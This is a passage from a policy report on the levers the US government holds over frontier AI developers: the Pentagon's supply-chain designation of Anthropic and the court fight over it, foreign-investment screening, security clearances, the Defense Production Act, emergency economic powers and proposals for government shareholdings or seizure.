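Lin had considered that argument and found it insufficient. Michael's memo expressly listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government had also argued in Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. If so, signing the new clause would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

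Both motives were probably present. The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude and kept it out of its contractors' defence work. It is a much weaker explanation for banning all business with the company, or for making the housing finance regulator stop using a chatbot. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling also matters to companies that never sell to the military, because any agency head can use section 4713. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained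 in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what might count as a risk.

The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing by the full court is likely, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this one. The government's appeal against her March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit, a different appeals court, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

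### What Anthropic's rivals did

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns. Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified network. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

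OpenAI appeared to have obtained roughly the limits for which the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. Whether it had depends on what those limits add to existing law. A clause that forbids only unlawful surveillance is compatible with "any lawful use", since it rules out nothing that the department was allowed to do. Anthropic wanted to rule out some surveillance that might be lawful. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but his objection to relying on existing law was the same one he had made to the Pentagon for months.

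Google and xAI also had Pentagon agreements, and Hegseth's January order covered any contract for AI services. Although OpenAI and Google were willing to deal with the Pentagon, some of their employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In Lin's court, 38 people who worked at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

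Competition between developers gave the Pentagon much of its power. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, give up the best models, or try to force a developer to comply. Because OpenAI was willing to sign that day, the Pentagon could do without Anthropic, at least once it had rebuilt its classified systems around other models.

### How severe the punishment was

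The dispute arguably shows that the US government can punish a developer severely, even for keeping restrictions the government had accepted for two years. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers with Pentagon ties.

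Anthropic made that estimate to persuade a judge to act urgently, so it had a reason to assume the worst. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post and limited the immediate damage. The estimate is better evidence of what the government could have done if no court had intervened than of what Anthropic lost.

Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends. Customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list risks liberally in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. Still, this risk had already partly materialised.

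The opposite reading is that the Pentagon used its strongest measures as a buyer without success, since Anthropic kept both restrictions. The company went public on 19 November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Investors evidently did not think that exclusion from defence work would cripple it, though the share price does not show how much business it lost.

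The government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos around the same time. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its designation of Anthropic in two courts.

The second reading is closer to the truth on the question of control. Hegseth failed to get Claude for every lawful purpose, as he had wanted. He had it excluded from defence contracts, but the department hardly needed a national security finding for that, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The designation mostly added a penalty for refusing Hegseth's terms.

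The penalty may have worked better on other companies. Washington Technology quotes an unnamed industry source who told Nextgov/FCW in April that contractors feared losing work over their past decisions or public positions rather than their performance. Anthropic could hold out because the Pentagon accounted for a small share of its revenue and a judge blocked the boycott within a month. A developer that earned most of its money from defence contractors might have run out of cash or signed before its first hearing.

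## Screening of investors and security clearances for staff

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's $100 million a year, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all needed far larger sums from investors, including funds owned by foreign governments. The US government can block some of those investors. It also decides which of a developer's employees may see classified information. Both powers apply to people and companies rather than to models, so they affect training and releases only indirectly.

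### How a foreign investment gets reviewed

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has nine senior members and is chaired by the Treasury secretary. It can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Since Congress widened its powers in 2018, it can also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these stakes only if the investor also gets a seat or observer on the board, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions.

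A full review has up to five steps:

1. The companies notify the committee. This is usually voluntary, but a deal that the committee has cleared is mostly safe from later action, while officials can reopen an unreported one at any time.
2. The committee has 45 days to assess the risk, with the help of a threat analysis from the director of national intelligence. (A short-form filing gets a 30-day assessment instead.)
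3. If the risk remains, the committee investigates for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. The committee can negotiate or impose conditions, for example that only US citizens handle certain data.
5. If conditions won't solve the problem, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The president can block the deal or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell.

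These periods total at most 120 days, although companies can restart the clock by withdrawing and refiling. CFIUS reported that the clock also stopped for more than 120 days in total in 2025 because Congress had let government funding lapse.

The companies must file in two situations. The first is when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business, meaning that the buyer gets at least 25 per cent of the votes and the government owns at least 49 per cent of the buyer. The second is when the business makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. The export-control lists largely determine what counts as critical, so the Commerce Department probably removed one ground for compulsory filing when it deleted the entry for model weights in November 2026. But technologies controlled under the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick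 cited against Anthropic also count as critical, so an export-control letter about a model could arguably make filing compulsory for some investments in its developer.

The committee stops or changes far more deals than the 11 that presidents have blocked since 1990. Of the 207 full notices in 2025, 25 ended in conditions, and companies abandoned seven deals because they couldn't satisfy the committee or wouldn't accept its terms. A president can also undo a deal years later. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment, in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2025. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) warns that the officials who look for unreported deals have more tools than ever.

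Government-ordered sales don't always happen, however. In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to undo its purchase of Musical.ly, which had become part of TikTok, but the government never enforced the order.

The statute exempts the president's decision from judicial review. Companies can still challenge the procedure, but only in the D.C. Circuit. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind farms. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the court ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not question whether the wind farms were a threat, and Ralls later sold them.

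### Foreign money in American developers

Foreign investors have put money into all three leading developers that raised funds privately. The table lists some of the larger known deals, mostly from the companies' announcements. The Mubadala figure comes from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had owned a stake in Anthropic.

| Investor | Developer | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | About $500 million of FTX's shares, March 2024 |
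| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Part of a $6.6 billion round, October 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Part of a $13 billion round, September 2025 |
| SoftBank, Japan | OpenAI | About 11 per cent of the company by the end of 2025 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion, early 2026 |

These large investments bought small stakes. Humain's $3 billion was about 1.2 per cent of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it took the company over. None comes near 25 per cent, so the committee probably had no jurisdiction unless an investor also got a board seat or inside technical information. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the committee looked at a deal, because filings are confidential by law.

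An investor can often avoid review by giving up the rights that trigger it. When G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, invested in the American AI chipmaker Cerebras, a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States delayed Cerebras' plan to sell shares to the public. The companies changed the deal so that G42 kept its stake but held non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared it.

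The developers' share structures also make foreign control unlikely. A foreign fund could own billions of dollars' worth of shares in Anthropic, or in xAI's parent, SpaceX, without being able to choose the board. According to Anthropic's registration statement, its founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Elon Musk has more than half the votes in SpaceX.

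Investors can also influence a developer without voting rights. A developer that hopes to raise another few billion dollars next year has a reason to keep this year's investor happy. Dario Amodei acknowledged in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which WIRED published in July 2025, that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power even if they got no formal role. Investment screening is badly suited to this problem because it examines the rights in a particular deal, while this influence comes from the prospect of a later one. A developer can refuse an investor itself, as Anthropic did when it ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company, citing national security, according to CNBC.

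US policy currently favours investment from allies and discourages investment from China. In 2026 the Treasury proposed a programme to speed up filings by investors it already knows, though the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* cautions that membership won't guarantee approval. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises companies on these filings, told MLex (2026) that the committee that reviews foreign investment was giving its greatest scrutiny to AI agents that can plan and act on their own.

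The committee can impose far-reaching conditions on a company in a covered deal. The agreement that let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, for example, gives the US government some rights in the American company. In principle, a similar agreement could require a developer to guard its weights better, or even to consult officials before a large training run. But the developer could avoid the conditions by finding another investor. Screening therefore gives the government strong control over ownership but little over training, unless a developer needs one particular foreign investor's money to build its next data centre.

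### American money in foreign developers

The United States also restricts outbound investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, through a Treasury programme that was set up under an order President Biden signed in 2023 and took effect on 2 January 2025. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported or is unaffected, without case-by-case approval, and the Treasury can void a banned deal or force a sale (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, 2026).

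For AI, the category depends on what the system is for and how much computation went into training it. An American venture fund that wants to buy 5 per cent of a private Chinese developer may invest but must tell the Treasury if the developer's largest model took more than 10²³ operations to train. The deal is banned if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The ban also covers systems of any size built for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The general limit of 10²⁵ is a tenth of the amount of computation at which California's reporting duties begin.

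In December 2025 Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law for seven years through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Act added countries, including Russia and Iran, as well as supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and left most technical details to the Treasury. Like CFIUS's powers, the new provisions are part of the Defense Production Act.

The Treasury published its plan for carrying out the Act on 22 October 2026. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* reports that the proposal would drop the computing thresholds and ban American investment in any AI system in the listed countries. "AI system" would include agent software, robots and self-driving cars. Rhodium attributes the change to the technology moving too fast for any single number to identify the advanced models. This is a fair criticism of the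 thresholds, but the new rule would treat a warehouse robot much like a frontier model.

The proposal also tries to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark, an American venture firm, in Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company whose main business activities are in China would count as Chinese wherever it is registered. The existing rules remain in force until the final version, which is due by 13 March 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

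The programme has been small so far. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notifications in 21 months, covering both chips and AI, though investors may have dropped other deals without reporting them. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Americans can therefore buy shares in Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. The rules hardly affect DeepSeek, because its founder's hedge fund financed it. The rules can deprive a Chinese developer of American money and the advice and contacts that come with it, but they give the US government no say in what the developer trains.

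### Who may see secrets

A personal security clearance is a decision that someone may see classified information up to a certain level, such as secret or top secret. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the person, and investigators then look into matters such as debts, criminal record, drug use and foreign ties. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which excludes many researchers at frontier developers. Even someone with the right clearance may see particular classified information only if their job requires it.

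A company that does classified work also needs a facility clearance. An agency or an approved contractor must again sponsor the company, and its senior managers usually need personal clearances. The government then checks for foreign ownership, control or influence that could expose secrets or disrupt classified contracts. The company must disclose foreign holdings of 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, and large foreign debts or revenues.

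A company with a foreign investor can still hold the facility clearance it needs for classified work. If the investor can't appoint a director, a board resolution that shuts it out of classified matters may be enough. If the company has a foreign parent, the government can insist that American citizens with security clearances vote the parent's shares, so that the parent keeps the profits but has little control. A company can also put its classified work in a separate subsidiary. If it can't agree on a remedy with the government, it loses the clearance and the classified work.

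These rules can apply to stakes that CFIUS could never review, and they continue for as long as the company wants classified contracts. SoftBank's 11 per cent stake in OpenAI is well over the disclosure threshold, so OpenAI would have to report the stake if OpenAI itself holds the clearance for its Pentagon work. In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Pete Hegseth about reports that SpaceX, a major defence contractor, had secretly allowed Chinese investment, and warned that such ties could threaten national security (Warren and Kim, 2026).

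The number of cleared staff at each developer does not seem to be public, but it is probably growing. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes developers recruiting from the intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. People who have recently left those agencies can often get their clearances back quickly. Government demand is rising too. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

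### Why courts rarely intervene

An employee who loses a clearance has little chance of getting it back in court. The main precedent is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington state and lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. A federal appeals court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals should examine whether the refusal was justified. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the board had no such power.

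The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, which outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess. It also said the president's power to protect secrets comes from the role of commander in chief. It concluded that courts should not review the merits of a clearance decision unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Courts can still check whether an agency followed its own procedures, and some judges will hear constitutional claims.

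The power to suspend security clearances gives officials a way to punish a company with much less legal risk than Hegseth took with the supply-chain designation. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. It employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The company replied that fewer than ten of its staff had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, but Krebs resigned within about a week. He said the decision was his own, so the episode doesn't prove the company gave in.

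Some risk remains. In 2025, Trump issued orders against law firms he disliked, which included action against their security clearances. Four federal judges struck down the orders, and the government appealed. The government had stated its motives openly in those orders, as it did in the measures against Anthropic. If officials had quietly revoked the same clearances for unspecified security reasons, the firms would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

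A frontier developer that loses its clearances can still train models and sell them to the public, so the harm depends on how much classified work it wants. The government isn't publicly known to have used either clearances or investment screening in its dispute with Anthropic.

### How secrecy adds to the government's leverage

Clearances matter for launches mainly because the test for covered frontier models is classified. Suppose that Halyard, the invented developer from the January 2027 incident, has six cleared employees. Officials tell them that its next model scored above the threshold and ask for a delay. Halyard's best expert on the model's hacking skills is Canadian and has no clearance, so the six can't show her the questions and she can't tell them whether the test was sound. The chief executive, who isn't cleared either, has to decide whether to delay the launch based on advice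 from colleagues who aren't allowed to explain their reasons.

Halyard's cleared staff also can't take a disagreement to the press, and a judge might never see the most important evidence. Ralls was entitled only to the unclassified part of the case against it. Because the government grants the clearances, it has considerable influence over who at the company can argue with it and what they may repeat afterwards. Even if the government never abuses this power, officials who ask for a two-week delay will meet less resistance if hardly anyone at the company can examine their reasons.

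Information also flows unevenly. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers that join the voluntary review may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, while officials decide how much of the test to reveal. The secrecy extends beyond the test. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty outside the administration about the trusted-partner programme, which companies badly wanted to join.

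This advantage has limits. Officials need help from the developers' experts, who know the models far better than they do, and they can arrange temporary access for an expert whose help they want. Halyard can also run its own hacking tests and publish the results. Most importantly, Halyard doesn't have to wait because of a classified score. It could still launch on schedule, though without knowing how strong the government's case was.

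Secrecy is hardest on small developers. A large company can hire a former intelligence officer who already knows people at the NSA. A start-up with no government contracts may have no cleared staff, and it can't get anyone cleared without a sponsor.

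## Compulsory orders, government shareholdings and seizure

A developer can refuse a defence contract, turn down a foreign investor or do without security clearances if it is willing to accept the consequences. It would have no such choice if the government ordered it to work for the state, took some of its shares or seized the whole company.

So far the US government has used only the mildest of these powers on frontier developers. In 2023 the Biden administration invoked the Defense Production Act to demand reports from them. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a much stronger part of the Act on Anthropic, but did not carry out the threat. The government has not taken a stake in a frontier developer or tried to seize one, although President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI have all raised the idea of a public shareholding.

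### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven parts called titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including Title II, which had allowed the government to requisition property. Titles I, III and VII remain.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two different powers to compel companies under Title I of the act. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers, which defence agencies do routinely, even for software. A developer that received such an order would supply its usual product, only sooner. Under the second, the president can make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence seems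 to need. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have hardly used it since.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that obeys gets legal protection against claims from customers whose orders it delays as a result.

The allocation power could conceivably affect training, though nobody has tried to use it that way. Officials might order a company that rents out data centres to serve a government project first, and a developer renting from that company would have to wait. To ration chips across the whole civilian market, the president would first have to find that they are scarce and essential to defence, and that the government couldn't meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption. Even then, the Act would be an odd way to ban a model, since it is meant to secure production.

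Title III allows the government to offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for goods it considers essential to defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in fiscal year 2027. A developer could accept Title III money for a power plant, with conditions attached, or decline it.

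Title VII contains the Act's definitions, its expiry date, and rules for agreements between competing companies that might otherwise break antitrust law. The 2023 reporting scheme was based on Title VII's power to demand information.

Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended it in the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. The new date appears in a draft of the bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the House passed the extension. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that members of Congress were discussing another stopgap at the end of November, to last until February or March. That stopgap would have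 to extend the Act again to keep the expiring provisions in force.

The Act also lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings, though they can arguably still place priority orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Act's provisions on screening foreign investment do not expire.

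A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The condition would limit the president only modestly, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

### Whether the Act could change Claude

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act on 24 February, during the dispute over Anthropic's two contractual restrictions, but it wasn't clear what he would order. He might have demanded the existing model without the restrictions or demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the first demand would have been much easier to defend in court.

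On the first demand, the government could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it sold no version of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. Anthropic's argument is slightly stronger because the company had relaxed other limits for defence users but never the limits on those two uses.

The regulations partly support Anthropic. A company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions, and the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of federal powers, thought neither side had a "slam dunk".

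Retraining looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily sell, it would have said so clearly. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, read the Act more broadly. The government could also cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item.

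The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. But it would also face the free-speech argument that, if training decisions are expression, an order to remove Claude's restraints might force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but it has not decided whether training a model is.

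The government could probably have compelled Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and it had a reasonable chance of removing the contractual restrictions. Its case for forcing the company to retrain the model was weak. Such an order would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would struggle to tell whether unwilling researchers had done the job badly on purpose.

Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey any order under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days. It never had to, because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the deadline, according to Lawfare. Hegseth instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. The two measures were hard to reconcile, since the threatened order treated Claude as essential to national defence while the designation treated its maker as a danger to it.

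The threat also drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that support could matter because the Act needs renewing so often.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury can freeze such property, but the government does not become its owner.

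A frontier developer is most exposed to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act when it sells to foreign customers or makes deals with foreign investors. President Biden's 2023 order on American investment in Chinese AI relied on this Act. The Act is poorly suited to controlling a training run in Texas funded by American investors. Officials might claim that a developer's foreign shareholders have an interest in everything it owns, but courts may be wary of such a broad claim. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's recent ruling striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs as a sign that courts are sceptical when officials find vast powers in ambiguous wording.

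Congress added an exception for "informational materials" in 1988 and widened it in 1994, so that sanctions on a country would not stop trade in books, films and news. The president may not restrict the import or export of such materials in any format, even indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exception to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, because its users exchange videos with people abroad.

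A chatbot's answers look at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do. But the Treasury's sanctions rules limit the exception to works that already exist when the parties make their deal, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. Model weights exist before anyone buys them, but nobody can read them for information. The exception also leaves out some items under export controls. A developer would therefore have a serious but uncertain argument against an order under this Act. No president is known to have issued such an order against an American frontier developer.

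### Youngstown and the limit on seizure

In April 1952, with a steel strike about to begin during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do this, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorised it. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it hadn't met them.

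Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

A president who seized a developer today would be in a somewhat weaker position than Truman. Congress has since let one of the two statutes, Title II of the Defense Production Act, expire. The other, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets a president take over a plant that refuses an order for military goods. But it covers "articles or materials" meant exclusively for the armed forces, which hardly describes a model that the developer also sells to the public.

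Youngstown restrains presidents but not Congress, which could authorise a seizure by statute. The case also took almost eight weeks to reach its final ruling, and Truman could then return the mills much as they had been. Officials who held a developer for eight weeks could copy its weights, and returning the company would not undo the copying.

### Owning a company and owning part of it

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company, or of enough of the company to run it, usually by law and against the owners' wishes. If the state pays the owners, this is a compulsory purchase. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. A state with a minority shareholding owns less than half the company and normally leaves its managers in charge.

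A state's say in a company depends on the rights attached to its shares as well as how many it holds. The table compares two existing arrangements with two proposals from 2026.

| | Size of stake | How the government gets it | Say in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | One "golden share" | Condition of Nippon Steel's purchase | Veto over certain decisions |
| Intel | About 10 per cent | Conversion of grants | No board seat, and it votes with Intel's board on most matters |
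| OpenAI's reported idea | 5 per cent | Gift of shares | Not reported |
| Sanders' bill | 50 per cent | Tax paid in new shares | Half the votes, plus directors |

The deal that gave the US government a stake in Intel in August 2025 is the precedent people cite most often for AI companies. The government has no board seat or special right to information, but it can buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. Officials can't forbid such a sale, but this option makes it less attractive to Intel's other shareholders.

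The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, according to a Reuters story in the Malay Mail (2026), and Trump regretted not asking for more. It gives the government little formal control, but Intel may still want to please such a powerful shareholder. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute suggested in Fortune (2025) that Intel might, for example, go ahead with a factory in Ohio even if it made little commercial sense.

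### The proposals of 2026

On 5 June Trump told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, who would become their partners. CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year (summarised in Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give 5 per cent (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

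A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth almost $88 billion at its first-day valuation of about $1.75 trillion, but it would give the government very little power over Anthropic because the founders' company holds most of the votes. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company.

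In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the frontier developers. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He did not say how the government would acquire the shares or what rights they would carry.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' plan is much more ambitious. He introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June, and his *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes its aim as public control as well as public income. The Act would tax companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI or advanced robotics. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that they would pay the tax in new shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares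 but own half as much of the company.

A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose directors for each company. Those directors would have to pursue public goals such as safety and workers' welfare, even when this harms the company. Half the votes could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one, so the fund would start with a veto. Its directors would also give it some influence over training and internal use.

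The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If it did, shareholders would surely argue that the tax was really a seizure without compensation.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, objects that the same owner would have directors on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive behaviour, but every director the commission appointed would have the same instructions. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects more broadly that a government that owns part of a company also regulates it, buys from it and may have to prosecute it. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes DeHaven's warning that such a government can't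 stay neutral.

That objection applies to Trump's idea too, and ownership could make the government less willing to use its other powers. A 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), which would give the government a reason to want the company to grow. A week after Trump's remarks in June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take down Fable and Mythos. If the government had held shares in Anthropic, that order would have put its own investment at risk.

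### Could the government take Anthropic cheaply?

Nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might be able to take control of the company for much less than its market value. Porcaro starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares, each worth $2 and carrying one vote. Taking every share would cost the government $200 million, but it could choose the board with only 51 per cent, which would cost $102 million.

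The price could fall much further at a company where voting power is separate from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 13 per cent of Meta's stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes. At Anthropic the separation is almost complete. A single Class T share gives the trust the power to elect most of the directors, and a single Class F share gives the founders a majority of the votes. Neither share has a claim on Anthropic's economic value.

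At Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion, which Porcaro used, 51 per cent of an ordinary company would cost $714 billion. Taking only the T and F shares would give the government control of Anthropic, and Porcaro thinks the compensation might be "well south" of the full price. As an illustration, if a court valued control at 2 per cent of the company, the government would pay $28 billion.

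Nobody knows how much compensation a court would award. Compensation normally reflects the market value of what the owner has lost, but these two shares have no market. The government would emphasise that the shares pay their holders nothing. The founders would reply that many buyers would pay a fortune to run Anthropic, and Porcaro accepts that the price would not be zero.

Anthropic's other shareholders would probably sue as well. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic warned them that the trust could act against their financial interests, and the company's legal form lets directors put its public purpose ahead of profit. But the shareholders accepted that risk with a particular trust, and a judge might well think that a government takeover was a different risk. Their case would be stronger if the government closed the business than if it kept the business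 running.

Founders' shares in technology companies often lose their extra votes when transferred. If Anthropic's charter applied the same rule to its special shares, the government might pay for control and receive two nearly worthless shares, unless Congress overrode the charter.

Youngstown is a larger obstacle, because the president would almost certainly need Congress to authorise the seizure. A Congress willing to do that could instead pass a law requiring licences for training runs, which would give officials much of the control they want without buying anything.

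The government also could not seize Anthropic's staff. Porcaro expects that engineers might leave and that Anthropic's rivals would be eager to hire them. A seizure would therefore secure Anthropic's existing models much more reliably than its ability to train new ones.

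## What China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and other states can do

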